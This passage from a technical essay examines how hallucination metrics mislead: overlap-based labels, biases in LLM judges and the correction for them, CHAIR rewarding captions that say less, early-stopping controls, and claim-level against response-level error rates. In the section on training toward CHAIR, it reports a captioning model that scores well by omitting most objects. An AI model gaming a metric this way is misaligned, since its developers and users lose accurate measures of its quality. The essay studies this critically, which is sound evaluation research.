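The detectors score answers without access to the reference. Perplexity measures how improbable the model found its own words. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies across ten sampled answers, and Eigenscore does something similar with the model's internal values. The table gives their AUROC for Mistral-7B on NQ-Open, with no example answers in the prompt:

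| | ROUGE-L labels | Judge labels | Drop as a share of the first value | Drop as the paper reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 | 32.1% | 47.2% |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 23.4% | 30.4% |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 31.5% | 45.9% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 12.8% | 14.7% |

Among all nine detectors in this test, answer length falls from 1st to 6th, and semantic entropy rises from 6th to 1st.

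Answer length predicts ROUGE-L labels well because ROUGE-L penalises long answers. The score is an F1 of the matching words, so when the reference is a single word, a correct answer of n words gets 2/(n + 1), which is below 0.3 once the answer has six words. In one example from the paper, the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and the reference is "1813". The model's 12-word answer names Jane Austen and gives 1813 as the year of publication, but it scores only 0.15 and counts as a hallucination.

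Mistral-7B often gave long answers. On NQ-Open, ROUGE-L marked only 7.8% of them as correct, while the judge marked 39.0% as correct. Any detector that gives long answers high hallucination scores will match the ROUGE-L labels well, and Eigenscore's correlation with answer length was 0.89 for this model.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves that random labelling errors pull AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any detector, but errors that correlate with a detector's scores bias its result. In the paper's experiments, response length was competitive with real detectors when the labels were based on word overlap, but came last when they came from LLM judges.

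Answer length still helps detect wrong answers, because they tend to be longer. With judge labels, it remains above chance, at 0.634 for Mistral-7B on NQ-Open. Averaged over the three datasets, though, semantic entropy beat every length measure for both models. *The Illusion of Progress* says that simple length measures "rival or exceed" detectors like semantic entropy, which they do on some individual datasets.

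### The 45.9% drop and the human check

The largest drop reported in the abstract of *The Illusion of Progress*, 45.9%, is for perplexity, whose AUROC fell by 0.268, from 0.852 to 0.584 (see the table above). The paper gets 45.9% by dividing the drop by the final value, while dividing by the starting value gives 31.5%. Another of its tables does divide by the starting value, so the same average drop for a detector called eRank appears as 16.7% there and 20.2% elsewhere.

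An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so neither percentage describes the loss well. Perplexity's margin above chance fell by about three quarters, from 0.352 to 0.084. But apart from answer length, no other detector's AUROC fell this far on any dataset in the study. On the same questions, the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B fell only from 0.709 to 0.700 with perplexity and from 0.778 to 0.742 with semantic entropy.

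The case for trusting the judge over ROUGE-L is based on 200 of Mistral-7B's answers to NQ-Open, each graded by three people.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.832 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.565 |

These figures and the abstract both imply that ROUGE-L catches most hallucinations but has low precision, although the text beside the figures says the opposite. The figures are consistent with how ROUGE-L labels answers, because a label that marks most long answers as wrong will flag nearly all hallucinations and many correct answers too.

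According to the appendix, the study also deliberately chose answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so the figures are weak evidence of how accurate either is on ordinary answers. The figures don't quite fit that description, either. If the two always disagreed, exactly one of them would catch each hallucination and their recalls would add up to 1, but both recalls are 0.957.

Counting refusals as hallucinations also affects the judge's labels. When the prompt included examples, Llama-3.1-8B refused 924 of the 4,150 SQuAD questions. The judge accepted 18.3% of its answers, so the hallucination rate is 81.7% of all questions, or about 59% if refusals aren't counted as hallucinations. A detector in this test gets credit for flagging "I don't have enough information" as a hallucination, even though it contains no false claim.

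### How often LLM judges are wrong

Replacing word overlap with a language model does not remove the problem if the model has the wrong instructions. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compared labels from seven LLM judges with human labels for 900 answers. Some prompts told the judge to flag anything the reference did not support, which would include the mention of Jane Austen. Others told it to flag only contradictions and false claims. For most combinations of judge and answering model, the second instruction brought the labels closer to the human ones and reduced the excess of false alarms. The judges included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and a judge's capability alone did not determine how strongly the instruction biased it.

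A judge can reject correct answers or accept wrong ones, so measuring its errors takes two numbers. Older judges mostly erred towards acceptance. *Judging the Judges* (2024) estimates how often a judge labels an answer "correct" when it is not applying the criteria properly. Its estimates imply that GPT-4 accepted 96% of correct answers and rejected 91% of wrong ones, while Llama-2-70B accepted nearly all correct answers but rejected only 66% of wrong ones.

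*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found much stronger leniency when 14 models judged feedback on students' faulty Python programs. Most judges accepted over 96% of valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of invalid feedback. Overall accuracy obscured this leniency because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback is right 90.7% of the time, slightly less often than a judge that accepts everything (92.5%).

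Other judges are too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge that graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions accepted 85% of the answers that people considered correct and rejected 97% of the wrong ones. It often rejected answers that were accurate but not specific enough. In *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A* (2026), an audit of 57 judgments found eight correct answers rejected and one wrong answer accepted. Researchers therefore have to measure the direction of a judge's bias for each task.

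Two judges can also have the same overall score and opposite biases. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five automatic judges that check whether a document supports a claim. On the ExpertQA dataset, GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of supported claims and rejected 53% of unsupported ones, while a smaller model, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, had nearly the reverse rates. On summaries of media interviews, one judge underestimated the hallucination rate by 12.3 points, and another with the same balanced accuracy overestimated it by 11.2 points.

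Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. In Jain and colleagues' study, a majority vote of all 14 judges rejected only 19.2% of invalid feedback. Letting any four judges veto an item raised that to 30.9%. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) attributes the limited benefit of juries to correlated errors, meaning that judges tend to make the same mistakes.

Some apparent judge errors are label errors. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) planted false claims for models to repeat, and counted a false alarm when a judge flagged an answer that had avoided the planted claim. People reviewed 25 of these false alarms and found that none were genuine. In 22 of them, the judge had spotted a different error in the answer.

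### Correcting for a judge's errors

If the judge's two error rates are known, one can correct the score it gives a system. Let a be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and r the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The judge accepts some answers rightly and some wrongly:

share accepted = a × true accuracy + (1 − r) × (1 − true accuracy)

Solving for the true accuracy gives

true accuracy = (share accepted + r − 1) / (a + r − 1)

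*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes this formula from Rogan and Gladen (1978). For the legal judge above, a is 0.85 and r is 0.968. If that judge accepted 50% of another system's answers, the corrected accuracy would be about 57%, so the estimated share of wrong answers would fall from 50% to about 43%.

Lee and colleagues use as their main example a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers (a = 0.9) and rejects 70% of incorrect ones (r = 0.7). The share of answers this judge accepts overstates true accuracy below 75% and understates it above 75%. It also understates the differences between systems. If a mitigation method raises true accuracy from 60% to 70%, the share accepted rises only from 66% to 72%.

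The order of the systems stays the same as long as a and r are the same for all of them. But a mitigation method may change the kind of errors a model makes, and therefore the judge's error rates. Suppose this judge accepts 72% of the answers of a model that is 70% accurate. A method then lowers accuracy to 65% but makes the false claims sound more plausible, so the judge rejects only half of them. The judge now accepts 76% of the answers, so the method appears to have reduced hallucination. For this reason, Godbole and Jia advise researchers who claim that one system hallucinates less than another to validate the judge on claims from both.

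In practice, researchers have to estimate a and r from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the judge have graded. The formula magnifies errors more when the judge is poor, because it divides by a + r − 1. This divisor is 0.82 for the legal judge but 0.21 for a judge with Jain and colleagues' figures of 96% and 25%. With the second judge, a two-point error in the share accepted becomes an error of almost ten points in the corrected accuracy.

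Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty from both the test set and the calibration set. In simulations with 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers, it contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while an interval around the raw score almost never did. On real comparisons between chatbots, however, their intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, which is too wide to detect the gains of a few points that mitigation papers often report.

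The correction can even make an estimate worse. Godbole and Jia estimated the error rates on one system's answers and applied them to five others, for four kinds of text:

| | Average error without correction | With the formula | With a tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 3.9 points | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| Recent news | 3.0 points | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Question answering | 14.4 points | 7.2 | 3.4 |
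| Descriptions of data | 15.4 points | 26.9 | 6.0 |

The formula helped in only one of the four cases. Results were worst when the calibration system hallucinated least, because it supplied too few wrong answers to estimate r. Adjusting the checker's cut-off until its estimate matched the human rate on the calibration system worked better in all four cases, but this requires a checker that outputs a score, not just a verdict.

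Researchers could also skip the judge and estimate the score from the human grades alone. Lee and colleagues found that, with the same number of human grades, this estimate was more precise than the corrected score for all seven judges they tested on chatbot comparisons. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the corrected score was more precise with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

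## How captions that say less score as more faithful

Faulty labels and judges affect whether a claim counts as correct. When a model writes freely, it determines how many claims there are to check. CHAIR does not penalise omissions, so an image caption can score better by mentioning fewer objects.

### CHAIR as a precision measure

CHAIRi is the share of object mentions that are wrong, so 1 − CHAIRi is precision. Suppose annotators have marked six objects in a photograph of a kitchen: a person, an oven, a refrigerator, a sink, a bowl and a cup. Here are two captions for it:

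- Long: "A woman stands in a kitchen next to an oven and a refrigerator, with a bowl by the sink and a microwave on the counter."
- Short: "A woman stands in a kitchen next to an oven."

| | Objects mentioned | Hallucinated | CHAIRi | CHAIRs | Object recall | Object F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long caption | 6 | 1 | 16.7% | 1 | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Short caption | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 33.3% | 50.0% |

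The short caption is the beginning of the long one, so a model that writes it isn't necessarily better at recognizing what is in the image. The short caption gets perfect CHAIR scores because it ends before the long one mentions a microwave that isn't there, but it also leaves out three objects that the long one correctly mentions.

Repetition can lower CHAIRi too, because CHAIRi counts every mention. If the long caption referred to the woman four more times, its CHAIRi would fall from 16.7% to 10%, even though it would still include the hallucinated microwave.

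Changing only the prompt can greatly improve a model's CHAIRs score. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that InstructBLIP had a CHAIRs of 60.9% when prompted for "a detailed description" and 3.1% when prompted for "a short caption".

They also tested the effect of training a model to do well on CHAIR. In reinforcement learning, a model generates captions and becomes more likely to produce the kind that earned high rewards. The reward was 1 − CHAIRi for one version of InstructBLIP and object F1 for another.

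| Reward | Precision | Recall | CHAIRi | CHAIRs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 72.9% | 71.3% | 27.1% | 60.9% |
| 1 − CHAIRi | 93.7% | 20.6% | 6.3% | 14.4% |
| Object F1 | 93.2% | 70.2% | 6.8% | 17.8% |

The model trained on CHAIR leaves out about four-fifths of the objects, yet it does better than the other trained model on both CHAIR scores.

### Six methods on three models

Mitigation methods that never use CHAIR as a reward can still have this effect. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* tests six methods that work while the model is generating text. VCD and M3ID are contrastive, AGLA and CAAC adjust how the model uses parts of the image, and CEI and AFTER edit its internal values. The models are LLaVA-NeXT, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, each with about 7 billion parameters. These are the results for two of them on 500 COCO images:

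| | LLaVA-NeXT: CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Recall | LLaVA-1.5: CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 33.0% | 9.1% | 64.7% | 46.6% | 14.8% | 79.6% |
| VCD | 42.6% | 10.7% | 69.9% | 53.8% | 16.0% | 80.0% |
| M3ID | 40.8% | 12.3% | 65.2% | 56.2% | 15.7% | 82.2% |
| AGLA | 29.6% | 8.2% | 59.4% | 55.2% | 14.7% | 78.2% |
| CAAC | 30.0% | 8.7% | 64.8% | 38.2% | 12.1% | 74.4% |
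| CEI | 30.6% | 9.8% | 64.5% | 31.0% | 9.5% | 68.6% |
| AFTER | 25.8% | 9.3% | 62.9% | 39.6% | 10.5% | 76.5% |

For LLaVA-NeXT, CHAIRs and recall correlate at r = 0.73 across these seven rows. On AMBER, hallucination (Hal) and coverage (Cover) correlate at 0.70. Methods that hallucinate less therefore tend to mention less, and the two contrastive methods hallucinate more and mention more.

With only seven points, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant. The paper gives no coefficients for the other two models, but its tables imply 0.90 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.79 for InstructBLIP on CHAIR, and 0.77 and 0.20 respectively on AMBER. The pattern is therefore fairly well supported on CHAIR and less so on AMBER.

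Whether a method preserves recall can depend on the model. On LLaVA-NeXT, CAAC and CEI hardly changed recall, and the paper's main text names them as the only methods that reduced hallucination while preserving recall. On LLaVA-1.5, recall fell by 5 points with CAAC and 11 with CEI, and the appendix attributes their low error rates "entirely" to risk suppression, the paper's term for avoiding errors by committing to less. Even on LLaVA-NeXT, CEI's success depends on the version of CHAIR, because CHAIRs fell but CHAIRi rose from 9.1% to 9.8%.

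The paper acknowledges one exception, AFTER, which lowered Hal from 31.3% to 30.3% and raised Cover from 48.7% to 51.4% with LLaVA-1.5 on AMBER. However, AFTER's setup includes training on AMBER data, so this is weak evidence that it would do the same elsewhere. AGLA came close to being another exception with InstructBLIP on AMBER, where Hal fell from 38.2% to 35.1% and Cover only from 54.1% to 54.0%.

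A model can't score higher by saying less on a test where it must choose an answer. The paper uses MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions that require looking at the image and cover perception, reasoning, science and mathematics. Overall accuracy rose in 5 of the 18 combinations of method and model, and no method raised it for more than one model. Accuracy on fine-grained perception fell in 14 of the 18.

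The paper's conclusion that the methods "systematically damage" fine-grained perception is too strong for these results. Each category has 250 questions, so each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 3 points, and most of the changes are around that size. The results do show that lower hallucination scores did not come with better answers about images.

### Stopping early as a control

A method that lowers recall may still do more than remove content from captions. One way to test this is to reduce the content of the original model's captions by some trivial means until recall is equally low, and then compare hallucination rates.

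The trivial means comes from earlier work on when captions end. A model ends a caption by choosing a special end marker instead of another word. Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024), in *Less is More*, argued that training on very detailed captions teaches models to keep writing after they have described everything they can make out. They changed the training so it no longer penalised the end marker where the reference caption continued. LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions shrank from 101 to 80 words, CHAIRi fell from 15.4% to 12.3%, and recall fell from 77.1% to 75.7%. They also plotted hallucination against recall for cutting captions off and for a length penalty, and both lost more recall or removed fewer hallucinations than their method.

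In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, Lee (2026) turned early stopping into a general control and studied four public versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that other groups had trained on preferences to reduce hallucination. RLAIF-V was trained on feedback from AI models, CHAIR-DPO on a reward based on CHAIR, and CSR on its own scores of its answers. HA-DPO was trained to reject answers with hallucinations inserted into them.

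These are their scores on 500 COCO images. The distinct-object rate is like CHAIRi but counts each kind of object once per caption. Object F1 combines the corresponding precision with recall.

| | CHAIRi | Distinct-object rate | Recall | Object F1 | Words | Kinds of object named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.4% | 26.4% | 80.5% | 76.9% | 90 | 3.2 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 7.4% | 68.4% | 78.7% | 93 | 2.2 |
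| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 7.3% | 65.1% | 76.5% | 78 | 2.1 |
| CSR | 5.5% | 11.4% | 66.0% | 75.7% | 75 | 2.2 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 21.5% | 76.2% | 77.3% | 84 | 2.8 |

Hallucination and recall fell in all four, and none had a significant gain in object F1. RLAIF-V came closest, gaining 1.8 points, but it gained only 0.5 on another 500 images. If precision is instead taken from CHAIRi, which counts repeated mentions, RLAIF-V's F1 is 2.9 points lower than the original model's.

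Lee's control works as follows:

1. At every step, add a constant to the score of the end marker. This is the end-of-sequence bias. A larger constant makes the model stop sooner but does not change the words before the stop.
2. Increase the constant gradually and record recall and the hallucination rate each time. Together these points form the stopping curve, which gives the original model's hallucination rate at each level of recall.
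3. Find the point on the curve where recall equals that of the preference-trained model, and compare the two hallucination rates there.

With greedy decoding, each shortened caption is the beginning of the full one, so a single run of the model gives the whole curve. Lee chose the constant on half of the test images and made the comparison on the other half, to avoid fitting the constant to chance features of the images.

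The stopping share is the part of the improvement that early stopping reproduces:

stopping share = 1 − (gain at equal recall / raw gain)

RLAIF-V, for example, lowers CHAIRi by 11.0 points, to 3.4%. The original model, stopped early enough to match RLAIF-V's recall, has a CHAIRi of about 7.6%, which is 4.25 points higher than RLAIF-V's. The stopping share is therefore 1 − 4.25/11.0, or 61% of the raw gain.

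| | Raw gain in CHAIRi | Gain at equal recall (95% interval) | Stopping share | Gain at equal recall, second image set | Stopping share, second image set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 11.0 | 4.3 (2.6 to 6.1) | 61% | 5.0 | 58% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 10.5 | 2.4 (1.0 to 4.1) | 77% | 4.6 | 61% |
| CSR | 8.9 | 1.3 (0.0 to 2.8) | 86% | 2.5 | 74% |

Early stopping thus reproduces 58% to 86% of the gain for these three models. HA-DPO's raw gain of 2.3 points is too small to estimate this share reliably, and at equal recall HA-DPO was no better than the original model on either set.

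RLAIF-V and CHAIR-DPO have similar raw gains, but RLAIF-V keeps significantly more at equal recall. The difference is larger on AMBER, where RLAIF-V lost less than 2 points of Cover. Early stopping reproduced only 20% of RLAIF-V's gain on that benchmark, compared with 64% of CHAIR-DPO's and 103% of CSR's, so CSR had no advantage left over early stopping.

Lee's curve also gives a rough check on CAAC, CEI and AFTER, because *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* used the same LLaVA-1.5 model and prompt. At a recall of about 76.4%, the model stopped early had a CHAIRi of 10.6%. AFTER had 10.5% at nearly the same recall, and CAAC had 12.1% at a lower recall. CEI had 9.5% at a recall of 68.6%, where the model stopped early had about 7.6%. The images differed, so small gaps mean little, but none of the three methods clearly beats stopping the model early.

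### Equal length is not equal coverage

Some earlier evaluations compared captions at the same length instead of the same recall. Lee also did this, using the end-of-sequence bias to match word counts. With lengths matched, early stopping reproduced only 0% to 22% of the gain for the same three models on the first image set.

Preference training made the captions name fewer kinds of object without making them much shorter. RLAIF-V writes slightly more words than the original model but names 2.2 kinds of object per caption instead of 3.2. Matching the two models on length therefore leaves the original model's captions unchanged, and the whole gain appears genuine. At equal recall, however, the preference-trained captions are 1.3 to 1.8 times as long as the stopped ones.

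The extra length also complicates the recall-matched comparison, because longer captions contain more repeated mentions, which dilute CHAIRi. CSR averages 6.2 object mentions per caption, compared with 4.3 for the original model stopped at about the same recall. Multiplying by their CHAIRi values gives about 34 hallucinated mentions per 100 captions for CSR and 29 for the stopped model. CSR's CHAIRs is also slightly higher, at 21.0% against 20.0%, so its small advantage at equal recall appears only on CHAIRi. RLAIF-V has an advantage on both metrics, with a CHAIRs of 14.8% against 22.4%.

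The original model can also do better than it does with early stopping. When Lee asked it to describe the image "briefly", its CHAIRi was 11.5% at a recall of 79.0%, compared with 13.2% on the early-stopping curve at the same recall. This difference was not significant on COCO, but a similar difference on AMBER was. The preference-trained models might therefore show a smaller advantage against a stronger control.

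Limiting the number of tokens is a weaker control than matching either length or recall. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) retrained only 32 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 1,024 attention heads, the components that determine which parts of the input the model uses. They also penalized object words whenever those heads attended little to the image. CHAIRs fell from 37.0% to 23.0% on 400 images, but captions shrank from 61 to 30 words and recall fell from 0.78 to 0.70. Sandhu and colleagues attribute part of the shortening to their training data, which used COCO's short human captions as the preferred answers.

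To test whether brevity explained the gain, they gave both models the same maximum number of tokens:

| Token limit | Original: words | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Modified: words | CHAIRs | CHAIRi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 49.5 | 28.0% | 10.7% | 27.9 | 21.5% | 9.1% |
| 80 | 60.8 | 36.5% | 13.8% | 29.6 | 23.0% | 9.6% |
| 128 | 84.2 | 51.3% | 17.9% | 43.7 | 21.5% | 9.2% |

The modified model has lower rates at every length limit, and its relative reduction in CHAIRs grows from 23% to 58% as the limit rises. But the two models' captions differ in length even under the same limit, as Sandhu and colleagues acknowledge, and the reduction grows mainly because the original model writes longer captions when the limit allows.

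It is fairer to compare rows with similar caption lengths. The modified model writes 43.7 words at a limit of 128 tokens, close to the 49.5 that the original writes at 64. Between these rows, CHAIRs still falls by 6.5 points, from 28.0% to 21.5%, but CHAIRi falls by only 1.5 points, compared with 8.8 when both models have a limit of 128. Some of the improvement therefore remains when the captions are closer in length, but most of it disappears. The paper doesn't report recall at these limits, so we can't compare the models at equal recall.

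### What the models lose and what they gain

A high stopping share does not mean that preference training works by making a model stop early. If it worked that way, making the trained model write more would bring back the missing objects. Lee tested this by lowering the score of the end marker. RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR wrote longer captions but recovered only 2% to 9% of their lost recall on COCO, and 94% to 96% of the additional object mentions repeated objects already in the caption.

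HA-DPO's longer captions were a real case of dilution by repetition. Their CHAIRi was 1.7 points better than the original model's. Their distinct-object rate was 1.2 points worse and their CHAIRs 2 points worse, but these two differences could be due to chance.

The original model's captions name nearly half of the objects that the three trained models miss. Lee therefore tried adding objects that only the original caption mentions to the trained model's caption, choosing those the original model was most confident about. On the second image set, this brought recall to within a point of the original model's 80.1%, but the distinct-object hallucination rate rose back to between 21.6% and 25.8%, compared with 26.9% for the original. More than half of the added objects were wrong. On these figures, most of the apparent gain disappears once coverage is restored, though RLAIF-V keeps more of it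 than the other two models.

Another of Lee's experiments tests more directly whether a model relies on the image. Lee took captions written by the original model and measured how much each trained model changed the probabilities of the objects in them. RLAIF-V lowered the probability of hallucinated objects far more than that of real ones. About four-fifths of this gap disappeared when Lee substituted a different photograph, so most of it depended on the image. CHAIR-DPO's gap was much smaller and stayed the same with the wrong photograph, which suggests that it learned which objects are risky to mention in general.

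On POPE, by contrast, RLAIF-V is 3.4 to 5.6 points less accurate than the original model, because it answers "yes" less often (33.5% of the time instead of 40.6% on the random version). When Lee shifted the original model's threshold so that it answered "yes" as often as each trained model, its accuracy came within 0.8 points of that model's on every version.

### When saying less is the better choice

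Yue and colleagues call their model's loss of recall a "beneficial compromise" because the model guesses less about things it cannot see clearly. This is reasonable, since someone who can't see the picture and relies on the caption may prefer a short, correct description to a full one with an invented object.

In Lee's figures, the original model names about 236 kinds of object correctly and 85 wrongly per 100 captions. RLAIF-V names about 200 correctly and 16 wrongly, so it avoids 69 hallucinations but omits 36 more real objects. It is the better model for anyone who considers an omission less than about 1.9 times as bad as a hallucination. The break-even point is about 1.5 for CHAIR-DPO and about 1.4 for CSR. Many users would consider omissions mild enough to prefer any of these three models to the original.

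The argument doesn't justify calling the whole change an improvement in perception. A user who wants cautious captions can get much of the same benefit by asking the original model for shorter ones.

The trade-off can also be much worse. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), a speech recogniser trained on recordings without speech invented text on 9.3% of non-speech clips, compared with 89.9% for a standard model. But it recovered only 41.1% of spoken phrases, down from 69.8% before that training. A test using only silence and noise would not have detected this loss.

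### Less hallucination at equal coverage

If hallucination falls while recall stays the same, saying less cannot explain the drop. Papers on several methods report this result on at least one model or benchmark.

*Same Attention, Different Truths* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest reduction on AMBER. Whenever the model names an object, the method finds the image regions that received the most attention and decodes the model's internal representation of them into words. If none of the words resembles the object, the method treats the object as a hallucination, hides those regions and generates the caption again. If the new caption still names the object, the method gives more weight to the words decoded from the image.

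| AMBER | Hal, greedy decoding | Hal, with the method | Cover, greedy decoding | Cover, with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32.0% | 14.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 31.7% | 24.1% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Shikra-7B | 47.0% | 30.3% | 52.0% | 52.3% |

Repetition can't explain these results, because Hal counts a description with any hallucinated object as hallucinated, however many correct objects it repeats. In the same table, PAI, which increases attention to the image, also did well, lowering Hal for LLaVA-1.5-7B to 18.4% with Cover at 50.7%. OPERA and DeCo reduced Hal less and lost about 4 to 5 points of Cover compared with greedy decoding. On COCO, the new method lowered CHAIRi for LLaVA-1.5-7B from 20.4% to 10.0%, but that test did not include recall.

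Yue and colleagues' end-of-sequence training also preserved coverage on MiniGPT-v2, where CHAIRs fell from 38.0% to 27.0% and recall went from 66.3% to 66.6%. But on the older LLaVA-7B, the same training lowered recall by 7.7 points and CHAIRi by only 0.6.

The F1 reward that Nguyen and colleagues used cut InstructBLIP's CHAIRi by about three-quarters and lowered recall by 1.1 points. This was a single training run, and the reward used the same COCO object classes as the test, so the model may have learned to avoid errors on those 80 classes in particular. On Visual Genome, a dataset with many more kinds of object, the share of wrong objects fell by less than a third, from 22.3% to 15.6%. Nguyen and colleagues did not report coverage for that test.

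## Counting errors per claim or per response in long answers and summaries

An evaluator can check a caption against a list of the objects in the image, but no such list exists for a biography or a medical answer. Evaluators therefore split long text into claims, check each one and combine the verdicts. They can report the share of claims that are wrong or the share of responses with at least one wrong claim. This choice can greatly change how much a model appears to have improved.

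### Splitting text into claims

*FActScore* (2023) introduced a widely used version of this procedure, along with a metric of the same name:

1. Split the response into atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information.
2. Check whether a chosen knowledge source, such as Wikipedia, supports each atomic fact.
3. Divide the number of supported facts by the number of all facts in the response, and average the result over responses.

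The sentence "Marie Curie, a physicist born in Warsaw in 1867, won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1903" contains five claims: her profession, her birthplace, her birth year, the prize and the year of the prize. Only the last is wrong (she won the chemistry prize in 1911), so the sentence scores 80%. An evaluator who treated the whole sentence as one claim would give it 0%. Claim-level rates are therefore not comparable when evaluators split text differently, even if the evaluators use the same source and make no mistakes.

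FActScore measures precision and leaves out prompts that the model declines to answer. The paper acknowledges that a model may score higher by abstaining often or stating fewer facts. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists three assumptions behind the metric: whether the source supports a fact is beyond debate, information in the source does not conflict or overlap, and every fact counts equally. Under the last assumption, "Marie Curie was a person" counts as much as the year of her prize.

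### F1@K and the target length

LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for long factual answers, comes with a metric that also rewards saying enough. Its checker, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), uses a language model and Google Search to decide whether each claim is supported. The metric, F1@K, combines precision with a kind of recall based on a target of K supported claims. If a response makes n claims and S of them are supported, then

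precision = S / n

recall at K = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1@K = harmonic mean of the two

Suppose answer A makes 10 claims, of which 9 are supported, and answer B makes 50, of which 42 are supported.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 9 of 10 | 42 of 50 |
| Precision | **90%** | 84% |
| F1@10 | 0.90 | **0.91** |
| F1@50 | 0.30 | **0.84** |
| Wrong claims | **1** | 8 |
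| Contains an error? | Yes | Yes |

Answer A leads on F1@K for every K up to 9, and answer B leads from 10 upwards. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of K, which depends on how much detail the reader wants.

F1@K can also be very lenient about false claims. For an answer below the target, it simplifies to 2S / (n + K), which has the same form as ordinary F1, so the break-even probability for an extra claim is again half the current score. Answer A has an F1@50 of 0.30, so adding any claim with more than a 15% chance of being supported would raise its score on average. If it added ten claims and only two were supported, its F1@50 would rise to 0.31 while its precision fell from 90% to 55%. Once an answer has reached the target, another claim helps only if it raises precision.

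Published results show the effect of K on real models. Bang and colleagues report that Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision on LongFact, 92.8%, but an F1@64 of only 73.5%. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest F1@64, 95.0%, and an F1@178 of 66.4%. If each model's answers were all close to its average, these scores imply about 39 supported and three unsupported claims per answer for Haiku, and more than 90 supported and at least seven unsupported for GPT-4 Turbo. A reader who wants a thorough answer would probably prefer GPT-4 Turbo, and one who can't check the claims might prefer Haiku.

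### How the response-level rate grows with length

If each claim has the same chance e of being wrong, and errors are independent, the chance that a response with n claims contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

| Claims per response | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of claims wrong | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18.2% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 2% of claims wrong | 9.6% | 18.3% | 33.2% | 63.6% | 86.7% |
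| 5% of claims wrong | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% | 92.3% | 99.4% |

If a mitigation method cut the share of wrong claims from 2% to 1% but answers grew from 50 claims to 100, the response-level rate would stay at about 63%. A method that left the claim-level rate at 2% but shortened answers from 50 claims to 10 would lower the response-level rate from 63.6% to 18.3%.

Errors tend to cluster within responses, because a model that misunderstands a question may get several claims wrong. Suppose ten responses contain ten claims each, and ten of the hundred claims are wrong. The claim-level error rate is 10%, but the response-level rate is 10% if all the errors are in one response and 100% if each response has one. Neither rate can be calculated from the other without knowing how the errors are distributed across responses.

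### Both rates in OpenAI's reports

OpenAI has published both rates for several models in its system cards, the documents on testing and safety that accompany a release. One chart in the GPT-5 card of 2025, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, gives these figures:

| | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
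| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

OpenAI describes gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3. From GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, the claim-level error rate fell by 26% and the response-level rate by 44%. Part of the difference arises because gpt-5-main makes fewer claims per response, which the figures imply fell from about 7.8 to 6.5. The response-level rate also counts only major errors, unlike the claim-level rate.

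In later comparisons, the error rate per response fell less than the error rate per claim. The table shows the relative fall in each. The GPT-5.2 row uses figures that the news site Aigazine took from OpenAI's card for that model.

| | Fall in wrong claims | Fall in responses with an error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to gpt-5-main | 26% | 44% |
| o3 to gpt-5-thinking | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking to GPT-5.2 Thinking | 47% | 34% |
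| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 23% | 3% |

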